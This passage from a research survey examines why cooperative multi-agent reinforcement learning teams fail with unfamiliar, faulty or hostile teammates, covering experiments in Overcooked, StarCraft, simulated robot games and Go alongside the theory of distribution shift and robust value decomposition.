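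Gessler and colleagues used independent Q-learning to train ten pairs of agents, each made up of an Alice and a Bob. All the pairs succeeded in self-play but failed with new partners. An Alice who has settled on button 3 lights up only bulbs 6 and 7, so her Bob never learns what bulb 10 means. A Bob who trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with the Alices from all ten pairs.

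No policy in the lever game can succeed with every partner, but in the Button Game one policy for Bob is a best response to every Alice, so he could avoid the entire loss without knowing who his partner is. The two games can still produce the same kind of cross-play matrix, so a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't prove that agents have incompatible conventions. The Button Game was designed to make this point, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is in other tasks.

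### Starting from other teams' states

The same problem could plausibly occur in Overcooked. In the original version, every episode starts from the same positions and every action has a predictable result, so a team could in principle get a perfect score by repeating a memorized sequence of moves. Gessler and colleagues tested agents from earlier research and found that when a human partner left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

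They then trained ten agents in each of the five standard kitchens, once with ordinary self-play and once with *state augmentation*. With state augmentation, the ten agents first play with each other, and the algorithm saves every tenth state. Each agent then trains with a copy of itself, as usual, but every episode starts from a random saved state. This cycle repeats ten times. Different agents never train together, and the total number of training steps is the same as in ordinary self-play.

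All the agents used independent PPO with parameter sharing and had no memory of earlier steps. The scores below are rounded averages. The gaps are the researchers' own figures, which sometimes differ by a point from what you get by subtracting the rounded scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
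| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

In the last three kitchens, some pairs of ordinary agents failed completely, but no pair of augmented agents did. Biswas and colleagues' cooks often failed together even after settling on the same recipe, and this result also makes it more likely that the cause was unfamiliar states rather than private signals.

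Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely attributable" to poor state coverage. This is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where 87% of the gap disappeared. The gap shrank by 58% in Counter Circuit but by only 40% in Coordination Ring, where most of it remained.

However, the figure for Coordination Ring understates how much the agents improved. Their cross-play score rose by 102 points to 198, only 16 short of the old self-play score of 214. Their self-play score also rose, by 55 points, because some agents discovered a more efficient strategy worth about 300 points. The remaining gap of 71 between the new self-play and cross-play scores is still an avoidable loss, but some of it probably comes from pairing agents that found the better strategy with agents that didn't.

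Conventions may explain some of the rest. The researchers think that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies. In Counter Circuit, cooks may also have to agree on whether to go around the middle wall clockwise or counterclockwise. Ten rounds of collecting states may also have been too few to cover a kitchen that large.

The test could overstate the importance of coverage because the researchers paired the augmented agents only with each other. Every agent had already started episodes from states that earlier versions of its test partners had helped to create. All ten also trained on the same pool of states, which may have given them similar habits. If most of the saved states had onions on a particular counter, for instance, all ten might have learned to use that counter. Pairing them with the ordinary agents would have shown how much of the improvement carries over to partners outside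 the group.

Even so, this is some of the best evidence on what causes brittleness. The network and learning algorithm stayed the same and no agent trained with a new partner, yet cross-play scores rose by 55 to 102 points in the three kitchens that had a problem.

### When one agent knows something the other doesn't

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen. Gessler and colleagues built a version in which each cook sees only its surroundings and only some cooks can see which recipe the customer wants. They also gave these agents a memory. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

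In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, one cook sees the recipe and the other has to prepare it. The first cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but doing so incurs a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. The Test-Time Protocol kitchens have no such button, so unfamiliar partners have to work out a code during the episode by watching which deliveries succeed. The Demo Cook kitchens have neither a button nor feedback, but the cook who knows the recipe can demonstrate it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

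| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounded Coordination Simple** | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| **Grounded Coordination Ring** | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Simple** | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| **Test-Time Protocol Wide** | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| **Demo Cook Simple** | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

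State augmentation didn't solve the problem in the first four kitchens. The largest improvement among them was 38 points, in Grounded Coordination Simple, where the standard deviations of the cross-play scores were above 100. We should expect this if the agents use arbitrary codes. When an episode starts from another team's state, an agent may see an onion in an unusual place, but its partner is still a copy of itself and uses the same code as before, so the agent never has to learn what the onion meant to the other team.

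In Demo Cook Simple, by contrast, augmentation reduced the gap from 138 to 54, about the same proportional reduction as in Counter Circuit. An ingredient in the pot is part of the dish, so a partner can infer something about the recipe from it without any prior agreement, much as with the light bulbs in the Button Game. Better coverage seems to help when an agent can work out the meaning of a partner's behavior from the task, and to do little when the meaning is a private code. This explanation may be incomplete, because in the larger Demo Cook kitchen the cross-play score rose only from 40 to 60.

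Methods that change the partner or the conventions didn't solve these kitchens either. In Grounded Coordination Simple, Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 4. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, raised it to 46, but its agents scored only 64 in self-play.

### One pair in many environments

A developer can also widen the range of training situations by changing the environment instead of the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, first tried this in a small game. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares that are equally far from both agents. They earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. Agents trained with ordinary self-play might learn that red goes up and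 blue goes down, and then fail with a partner that learned the opposite.

Jha and colleagues trained another pair on the same game with random positions for the agents and the squares, leaving out the original arrangement. In that arrangement, these agents got a normalized score of 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.955 for an agent that always responded perfectly. FCP agents adapted fairly well to new partners in the arrangement they had trained on, but failed when the squares moved.

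This result has another possible explanation besides better coverage. When the green squares can be anywhere, "red goes up" is no longer a useful convention. Random arrangements therefore work similarly to Other-Play's relabeling of colors, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing more states from the benefit of losing an arbitrary convention.

The researchers then built a generator for Overcooked that can make about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. They trained agents on these with self-play for 3 billion steps and gave the competing methods the same number of steps in a single kitchen. In the five standard kitchens, which were excluded from the generator, the agents trained in many kitchens got higher cross-play scores than agents trained in those five. FCP and E3T both scored zero in 100 other new kitchens. E3T, the strongest single-kitchen method, makes one partner's actions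 partly random during self-play and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do.

Jha and colleagues point out that high cross-play scores can mislead if every training run finds the same strategy. They therefore also paired agents trained with different algorithms, and the results still favored training in many kitchens. The state-augmentation experiment has no comparable check.

Some of these agents then trained for another 100 million steps in one standard kitchen. Their cross-play scores improved there but fell in the 100 new kitchens. Evidently, an agent can lose some of what it learned from varied early training if its later training is narrow.

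Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the hardest standard kitchens. The agents trained in many kitchens scored higher with people than FCP agents did, but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the kitchen they were tested in. The agents trained in many kitchens collided with people least often, and people rated them the most adaptive. The researchers suggest that keeping out of each other's way is useful in nearly every kitchen, so agents learn it as a general habit.

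*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a way to vary training without changing the kitchen. The method penalizes agents for entering certain states, so the training partners have to find other ways to do the task. In a comparison on the original Overcooked, the method had the highest cross-play scores and strong self-play scores.

### Partners that fail during training

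Training with new starting states and new kitchen layouts still pairs an agent with a partner that cooperates as well as it can. To prepare a team for partners that don't, researchers make teammates fail during training. If this restores most of the performance the team loses when a teammate deviates, the network was able to represent a good response but the original training didn't teach it.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (AAAI 2023), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues trained QMIX teams in StarCraft against attackers that could override a few actions per battle. In each attack, the chosen unit takes the action its own Q-function values lowest. Their method, ROMANCE, keeps a varied set of attackers and improves them as the team learns. For comparison, they also trained teams with random attacks. The table shows the teams' win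 rates, averaged over six maps.

| Training | No interference | Random faults | Unseen attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary QMIX** | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| **QMIX with random attacks** | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| **QMIX with ROMANCE** | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Ordinary teams lost 63 points when they faced unseen attackers, and training with ROMANCE recovered 51 of those points, so at least four fifths of the loss was avoidable. Without interference, ROMANCE training did not reduce average performance, although the win rate on one map fell from 98% to 94%.

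Training with random attacks hardly helped against random faults. This fits the exploration argument, because isolated random actions are the one kind of deviation that ordinary QMIX training already includes. The attackers choose the worst actions at the worst moments, a combination that exploration rarely produces.

On a map with several types of unit, an attack drew one unit away from its group. Ordinary units continued their assault without their teammate and suffered heavy losses, while units trained with ROMANCE retreated and waited for it to come back. Waiting is sensible when the disturbance is short, but if the teammate never returns, it could be just as harmful as ignoring the absence.

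The protection carries over only partly to attacks heavier than those in training. On the 2s3z map, the teams trained with up to eight overridden actions per battle. ROMANCE teams won 82% of battles against eight overridden actions and 42% against fourteen, while ordinary QMIX won 27% and 3%. The test attackers were new to every team, but they came from additional runs of ROMANCE, so they were probably closer to what the ROMANCE teams had practiced against.

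In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) replaced whole agents instead of single actions. Their method, RADAR, keeps a cooperative and a hostile version of every agent. In each phase of training, it randomly sets how many team members are hostile. It trains the two sides in turn, using VDN to divide the reward within each side. The researchers tested the cooperative agents in a hunting game and a simulated factory, with both cooperative and hostile partners from separate training runs.

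RADAR had the best worst-case result in three of the four settings. With cooperative strangers, it did slightly worse than ordinary methods in three settings and best in the fourth, a factory with 16 agents. The ordinary methods had especially poor worst-case results there, although more agents should make it easier to compensate for a few bad ones. One of these methods used independent learning and two used central information, but all three generally cooperated well and had poor worst-case results in the large factory. This is some evidence that central information isn't the main cause of the brittleness.

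More hostility in training doesn't always help. When a single cooperative agent trained among hostile ones, it improved quickly at first and then got worse, because its opponents learned to block it completely, leaving it no reward to learn from. In the main comparison, the method that trains every agent as if all its teammates were hostile had the worst results.

Mguni and colleagues show that the timing of failures matters too. Their method, MARTA, trains an additional agent, the Switcher, to decide when a teammate should malfunction and which one. The Switcher is penalized for each malfunction, so it learns to save them for the moments when they do the most damage. In a traffic task, it concentrated them at intersections and at the entry and exit points. Teams trained this way did better than teams trained with malfunctions at random moments. Which states agents see in training therefore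 matters as well as how many, because practice is more valuable in states where a failure has serious consequences.

In tests with faults, MARTA raised QMIX's final return by 11% in the traffic task and 45% in a task where agents gather food together. In StarCraft, it improved results by 115% with three Marines and 9% with eight. The smaller team has fewer spare units, so each failure matters more. MARTA also did better than the Bayesian method of Li, Guo and colleagues when faults moved between agents in the test in a way they hadn't in training. The two methods did about equally well when the same agent failed in training and in the test. These comparisons used only three training runs per method, and all of them involved faults, so they don't show whether the protection reduces performance when every teammate works properly.

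### States in which an intact team fails

A team can also fail when nobody deviates. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) started trained teams from 25,000 random states in each of several simple games. It counted an episode as a failure if the reward was more than two standard deviations below the team's average. By this measure, the teams failed in 0% to 5.6% of episodes. These rates depend strongly on the definition, because about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies that far below its average.

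The researchers developed DisQ to find such states without playing every episode. Agents with a shared reward should expect roughly the same return from the same state, so DisQ compares the highest value in each agent's Q-function and selects starting states where these values are unusually far apart. For this comparison, the researchers defined failures as the worst 5% of episodes from random starting states.

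In a game where one agent has to tell another which landmark to go to, about 11% of episodes from the selected states failed, more than twice the normal rate. The rate was 8.5% in a game where two agents with separate networks have to cover two landmarks, but only 3.4% with three agents that shared a network. In a game about fighting zombies, the selection made no difference.

A low reward doesn't necessarily mean the agents failed to coordinate. In the landmark-covering game, agents with separate networks collided in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes. Agents with a shared network collided in 22% of failures and 16% of other episodes. In the signaling game, the agent that moves ended up closest to a wrong landmark in about 99% of failures, but also in about 64% of other episodes. The standard version of this game has three landmarks, so an agent that ignored its partner would be wrong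 about 67% of the time. These teams had apparently learned little about communicating, so they are a poor model of a team that works almost perfectly until a member deviates.

The results also suggest that disagreement between agents can warn of failure when they have separate networks, but not when they share one. Gross and colleagues call training "centralized" when the agents share a network and "decentralized" when each has its own, so their comparison tests the effect of parameter sharing. In the two-agent covering game with separate networks, the agents' expectations differed widely at some point in 82% of failures and 38% of other episodes. With a shared network, the figures were 26% and 25%. Agents with the same weights can disagree only because they observe different things, so a mistake they share may produce no disagreement.

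Such weak spots complicate every experiment with a deviating teammate. Suppose a team fails from 5% of the states it normally meets, and a new partner brings it into those states five times as often. The team will then fail in about 25% of cases, even if it handles each state as well as it did with its old partner.

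## Whether this brittleness differs from ordinary distribution shift

Machine-learning systems often do worse on data unlike their training data, whether or not they have teammates. If a deviating teammate is just another source of unfamiliar data, more varied training should make teams robust. Otherwise, some of the drop in performance will remain however varied the training is.

Two forms of distribution shift matter here. In *covariate shift*, a system receives new inputs, but each input still has the same right answer. For example, a program that learned to recognize cats from daytime photos may be given photos taken at night, which look different but should still be labeled the same way. In *dynamics shift*, the same action has new consequences. A driver who brakes at the usual distance from a junction will slide into it if there is ice, even if the road looks the same as yesterday.

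### The partner as part of the environment

Suppose agent 1 takes action $a$ in state $s$ while its partner takes action $b$, and the state changes to $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$. If the partner follows a fixed policy $\mu$, agent 1 faces the transition probabilities and rewards

$$P_\mu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),\qquad r_\mu(s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

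For agent 1, this is an ordinary single-agent problem in which the partner's policy is part of the environment. If the partner remembers earlier steps, its memory is part of the state. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) uses the same construction from the attacker's side, with the victim as part of the environment.

With a new partner $\delta$, the team visits different states, which is covariate shift. The transitions $P_\delta$ and rewards $r_\delta$ also change in states that agent 1 knows well, so a different action may now be best there. This is dynamics shift, if the term includes changes in reward.

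The size of the second change depends on how much the teammate's behavior changes. Li and colleagues' disturbed teammate followed its own policy 80% of the time, so for the others, $P_\delta=0.8\,P_\mu+0.2\,P_{\hat\mu}$, where $\hat\mu$ is the disturbed behavior. The probability of any outcome of a step therefore changes by at most 0.2. A completely different teammate can change the probabilities entirely.

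Two of the earlier games each isolate one kind of shift. The Button Game shows covariate shift, because an unfamiliar partner lights up bulbs that Bob has never seen, but each bulb still means the same animal. One round of the joining game shows dynamics shift. It has only one state, so agent 1's input can't change, but when agent 2 stops joining, agent 1's best action changes from joining to working alone.

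The distinction between covariate shift and dynamics shift is less clear when agents have memory. A history of refusals is a new input, but the best response to it depends on whether the partner refuses occasionally or always. As the VDN calculation showed, including a few partners who always refuse in training is enough to change the best response to such a history. Varied training can therefore turn dynamics shift into covariate shift, but only to the extent that the agent can tell from the history what kind of partner it has.

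### What varied training could and couldn't recover

This suggests a further split of the avoidable loss. Suppose the partner $\delta$ comes at random from some range of possible partners, and let $\mathbb E_\delta$ be the average over that range. The average avoidable loss is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_\delta\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\delta)-\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_\delta J(\pi',\delta)}_{\text{not knowing the partner}}\;+\;\underbrace{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_\delta J(\pi',\delta)-\mathbb E_\delta J(\pi,\delta)}_{\text{poor preparation}}.$$

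The first part is the gap between agents that know their partner from the start and the best single policy for the whole range of partners, which can use its history to infer who its partner is. The second part is the gap between that policy and the trained one, and only this part can shrink with better training.

| Game | Not knowing the partner | Poor preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **Levers: the partner is equally likely to use any of ten** | 0.9 | 0 |
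| **Button Game: Bob guesses when he sees unfamiliar bulbs** | 0 | 10 |
| **Joining game, one round: agent 2 refuses half the time, agent 1 always joins** | 3 | 4 |

There are three views of the brittleness, and each could turn out to be wrong:

- **It is ordinary distribution shift**, and wide enough training would remove nearly all of the avoidable loss. Agents that still fail after practicing in the situations new partners create would count against this.
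- **It is a coordination problem**, because incompatible conventions leave no single right action until the agent knows its partner. A policy that succeeds with every competent partner would refute this for the task in question, as a well-trained Bob does in the Button Game.
- **It is an adversarial problem**, because a hostile partner searches for the most harmful shift and can search again after the agent improves. This would be doubtful if random deviators did almost as much damage as trained ones, or if training against some attackers protected a team from new ones.

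### Unfamiliar behavior by itself

Gessler and colleagues' Overcooked results fit the first view in the kitchens where state augmentation helped, and the second view in most of the kitchens where one cook had to tell the other the recipe.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar behavior alone can make a trained agent fail. Their agents control simulated robots in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In one game, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker to cross a line. In others, the robots wrestle or play out a penalty kick. The agents had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents.

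Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent with one that moved at random or lay limp. These opponents won less than 1% of the running and wrestling games. They won as many as 30% to 50% of the penalty kicks, but a goalkeeper also wins those if the kicker misses. The researchers conclude that most of the agents could handle unfamiliar observations not designed to fool them.

Lin and colleagues' team, by contrast, lost nearly every battle with a random Stalker. The main difference is probably that the random agent was a teammate rather than an opponent. A limp blocker looks strange to the runner, but the runner should still run for the line, and doing so is easier. When a Stalker acts randomly, its team loses the help of one of its five members, and the other four may need to act differently. This suggests that teams fail less because of strange inputs alone than because they lose help and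 the right actions change. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the robots had trained against many versions of their opponents, while the StarCraft team had trained with one set of partners.

### Value decomposition for a changed environment

Engineers already have methods for dynamics shift, and Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, brought one of them to VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. Their method considers a whole set $\mathcal P$ of environments that resemble the training environment, and values each joint action by its worst case in that set:

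$$Q^{\mathcal P}_{tot}(h,a)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}Q^{P}_{tot}(h,a).$$

Since the agents still act separately, they need a robust version of IGM, which Qu and colleagues call DrIGM. It requires that when each agent picks the action with its highest robust individual value, the resulting joint action maximizes $Q^{\mathcal P}_{tot}$.

It isn't enough for each agent to prepare for its own worst case, as an example from the paper shows. Two agents choose between actions 1 and 2, and the environment is either A or B:

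| | Value in A | Value in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose 1** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1, agent 2 chooses 2** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2, agent 2 chooses 1** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Both choose 2** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both environments, the team value is the sum of the agents' individual values. Agent 1's worst-case values are 0 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, and agent 2's are 0.5 and 0.4. Agent 1 therefore chooses action 2 and agent 2 chooses action 1, which guarantees only 0.6 when the team could have had 0.7. The mistake arises because agent 1's worst case is environment A for action 1 but environment B for action 2.

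The solution is for all agents to use the same worst-case environment. Qu and colleagues define this as an environment that is worst for the team at its best joint action, but that isn't quite enough. When both agents choose 1, A and B are equally bad, so A meets the definition, yet in A the agents would again choose 2 and 1. The shared environment must be the worst for *every* joint action at once. Such an environment exists because the paper's uncertainty sets allow a separate worst case for each joint action. This gap in the theorem doesn't affect the algorithms, which fit the team's worst-case value directly.

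In one version, the environment behaves as it did in training with probability $1-\rho$ and arbitrarily badly with probability $\rho$. If the worst that can happen is a state that never gives any more reward, the training target becomes

$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\max_{a'}Q^{\mathcal P}_{tot}(h',a').$$

This is the ordinary target with a lower discount factor. In one of the paper's tasks, heating and cooling a building, an episode is a day of 288 five-minute steps and $\gamma$ is about 0.997. Setting $\rho$ to 0.1 would lower the discount factor to about 0.90, so the agents would effectively plan about 50 minutes ahead instead of a day. A second version limits how far the probability of any event can differ from its value in training, and has a more complicated target.

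Each team trained in one climate and season and was tested in others. When both changed, the second version raised the normalized return from 0.44 to 0.63 with VDN, from 0.48 to 0.52 with QMIX and from 0.65 to 0.73 with QTRAN. The QMIX gain is smaller than its standard error. On a StarCraft map, the agents observed enemy positions with random noise added. Small values of $\rho$ improved the win rate, while large ones made the agents too cautious. In several cases, robust training also improved returns in the original environment.

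None of these tests replaced a teammate, and the uncertainty set doesn't include that change. It covers different outcomes of a given *joint* action, which already specifies what every teammate does. The target also assumes that all agents will choose the best joint action at the next step. A single round of the joining game has no next step, so the robust version of VDN or QMIX would learn the same policy as the ordinary version, and agent 1 would keep joining. Qu and colleagues treat adversarial teammates as a separate line of research.

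Some faults are a partial exception. If a teammate chooses the right action but a worn motor carries out a different one with probability at most $\rho$, the resulting transitions are within the uncertainty set, although the method doesn't account for the change in reward. A teammate that always does the wrong thing would require $\rho=1$, which would shrink the target to the immediate reward $r$ and make the agents ignore the future.

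If training finds the exact solution, the method guarantees that the team's return in any environment in its set is at least the worst-case value. The best joint policy lacks this lower bound. Extending the guarantee to deviating teammates would require a set of possible partners whose actions the team doesn't control.

### When the right action depends on the partner

An agent that doesn't know its partner's convention can try to learn it during play. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, show that this can't always work. They begin with a game that repeats forever:

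| | Partner plays $b_1$ | Partner plays $b_2$ | Partner plays $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays $a_1$** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent plays $a_2$** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays $b_1$ until the agent first plays $a_2$, then switches to $b_3$ for good. Another plays $b_2$ until the agent first plays $a_1$, then also switches to $b_3$ for good. An agent that knew which partner it had could earn 2 per round with either. An agent that doesn't know can average at most 1.5, by choosing one action at random and staying with it. The 0.5 difference comes entirely from not knowing the partner, so no amount of training could recover it.

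Early mistakes with these partners can do lasting harm, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners with whom the agent can always recover. With such a partner, an agent that commits to an action gets the same long-run average reward whatever it did before. Even so, they prove that no learning algorithm can do as well as the best fixed action with every such partner.

The proof uses the lever game, repeated forever. If a learner eventually settles on one lever, the partner can pull levers at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, the partner matches only the lever the learner was least likely to settle on. The learner probably stays with a different lever and scores in only one round out of $N$, where $N$ is the number of levers.

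A learner that never settles on a lever has the opposite problem, because it gives up on each one too soon. The partner can predict how long the learner will stay with a lever, and pull at random for slightly longer than that before starting to match. Any lever would eventually earn points if the learner stayed with it. For learners that might either settle or keep switching, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments. With ten levers, every learner has some partner with whom it earns at least about 0.32 points per round less than it could have, out of a maximum of 1.

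This partner rewards commitment and is forgiving, but the proof constructs it with full knowledge of the learner's algorithm, so the choice of partner is as hostile as any attacker's. For some learners, no computer could run the partner's strategy, and it remains open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all partners, but an agent could still do well with the partners it is likely to meet.

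A milder version of the problem arises with natural partners. In *fictitious play*, a classic learning rule, a player responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. If an agent has played $a_1$ for 1,000 rounds, a partner using this rule will follow it to $a_2$ only after more than 1,000 rounds of $a_2$. An agent that tried $a_2$ for 100 rounds would wrongly conclude that $a_2$ doesn't work.

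Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally, for instance by reasoning only a limited number of levels deep about each other. Biswas and colleagues built NestRL on this idea. Their formal model treats the partner's convention and way of adapting as a hidden part of the state. To coordinate, the agent must infer this hidden information in time, and the performance it loses depends on how quickly it can identify the convention from the partner's behavior. In Sriraman and colleagues' tasks, which had only a few conventions, this loss was usually small.

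The coordination view can't explain failures with a partner that has no convention. A StarCraft unit that moves at random has no plan that its teammates could adopt. They would still benefit from knowing that it is useless, but Li and colleagues' battles with four Marines suggest that they lose little in finding this out.

### A partner that searches for weak points

Gleave and colleagues also trained opponents specifically to beat their robots. These attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the robots had. In the running game, the best attacker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

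To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a fixed, typical position for its opponent instead of the real one. This "masked" runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, but it lost 78% of games against a normal blocker, up from 47% without the mask. The attacker was therefore winning through what the runner observed. Running for the line would still have worked, so this is covariate shift.

The attacker caused only a slightly larger shift than a random opponent did, measured by how far activity in the victim's network departed from the patterns the researchers had modeled as normal. But random opponents almost never won the running game. How unfamiliar the inputs are is thus a poor guide to how much harm they do, and the attacker finds the few harmful ones by search.

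Attackers seem to do better when they control more of what the victim observes. In wrestling, they were much less successful with four-legged robots, whose joint positions fill 15 of the victim's inputs, than with humanoids, whose joint positions fill 24. But the two robots also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over.

The clearest difference between a hostile partner and ordinary distribution shift, such as an icy road, is that a hostile partner can adapt after the policy is retrained. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new attacker had to use a different method, tripping the runner up, so retraining may have closed off the easiest attack. Retraining also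 made the runner worse against normal blockers. A runner retrained only against the attacker could no longer play well against them, and one retrained against both lost to them 57% of the time instead of 48%.

A group that included Gleave later applied the same approach to KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateur players could easily beat it. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring before the program detected the danger. Human players learned to do the same. Some of the researchers then tried several defenses, including repeated training against new attackers, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. Such weaknesses can therefore persist in programs that are very strong against normal opponents, and they aren't limited to simulated robots with many joints.

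Gleave and colleagues chose competitive games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task. A hostile teammate can reduce the team's reward in ways that no policy could prevent.

In teams, how much searching for harmful actions matters seems to depend on how much the attacker controls. Lin and colleagues found that a Stalker acting randomly did almost as much damage as a trained saboteur, because losing a whole unit was already very harmful. Yuan and colleagues' attackers could override only a few actions per battle, so the choice of actions mattered far more.

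Peng and colleagues also found that the quality of the search matters. Their hostile bystanders usually can't see the whole battlefield or the team's reward, so the researchers trained a network to estimate how much harm each action does. On a map with eight Marines, bystanders trained with these estimates reduced the win rate by 80% on average, compared with 20% for those trained with a more traditional reward. On another map, both methods reduced it by 90%.

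Training against attackers seems to have protected teams better than it protected the robots. Yuan and colleagues' ROMANCE teams held up well against new attackers, but those attackers were not trained against the improved teams. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner failed when it faced an attacker trained against it.

### How harm grows with the number of attacked agents

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on the harm an attacker can do. They study teams that have to keep a safety cost, such as one for collisions, below a threshold. The attacker distorts the observations of $m$ agents by at most $\epsilon$. An attack that lasts one step can then raise the expected future safety cost by at most

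$$2m^2\,\epsilon\,L\,c\left(p_{\text{unsafe}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $L$ measures how sharply an agent's action probabilities can change with its observations, $c$ limits a single agent's influence on the cost, $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the highest possible chance that the next state is unsafe, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For an attack that lasts the whole episode, the limit also has a term that grows with $m^3\epsilon^2$. The result assumes that

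- all policies stay fixed, and small changes in an agent's observations cause only small changes in its action probabilities;
- the other agents' observations remain accurate;
- a change in one agent's action can change the expected cost by only a limited amount.

The attacked agents also keep following their own policies, so the result doesn't cover a teammate that someone has replaced. A replaced teammate's action probabilities can change completely, so the bound needs 1 in place of $L\epsilon$. It then guarantees little more than that each replaced agent does no more harm than a single agent can do.

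The formula's assumptions imply a stricter one-step limit on harm, which grows in proportion to the number of attacked agents, $m$, rather than to its square. If the attacker distorts the agents' observations one agent at a time, each distortion shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$, so it raises the expected cost by at most $L\epsilon c\,(p_{\text{unsafe}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma))$. The total for $m$ agents is at most $m$ times this amount.

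The paper's own measurements also show slower than quadratic growth. In a task with simulated robot hands, the version of the attack that targets the safety cost increased that cost 1.6 to 3.2 times as much with three attacked agents as with one, depending on how the team had trained. With quadratic growth, the increase would have been nine times as large.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the safety cost can rise while the reward stays normal. With three of six agents under attack, one team's safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4, while its reward went from 618.7 to 626.6. This team would show no loss, avoidable or unavoidable, if measured by reward alone.

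### Which account fits which deviator

When the teammate is a competent partner from another training run, whether the failure is ordinary distribution shift depends on the team's conventions. If an agent can work out the meaning of its partner's behavior from the task, as in the Button Game, the failure is covariate shift, and better state coverage can fix it. If the partner uses an arbitrary code, the coordination account fits, and the agent needs time and feedback to learn the code. Both failures can occur without anyone searching for the policy's weak points.

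A faulty or random teammate mainly causes dynamics shift, since it changes which actions are right in situations the other agents may know well. Training with lasting faults can prepare those agents for this. The loss that remains after such training is mostly unavoidable, apart from what the team loses while detecting the fault.

A hostile teammate fits the adversarial account to the extent that it does more harm than a useless one. Lin and colleagues' saboteur did only slightly more, so their team's failure looks much like that of a team with a broken unit. The difference is larger for attackers that control a few actions or mislead their teammates. In those cases, a defense has to withstand new attackers trained to beat it, because success against the old ones is little evidence about the weaknesses a new search would find.
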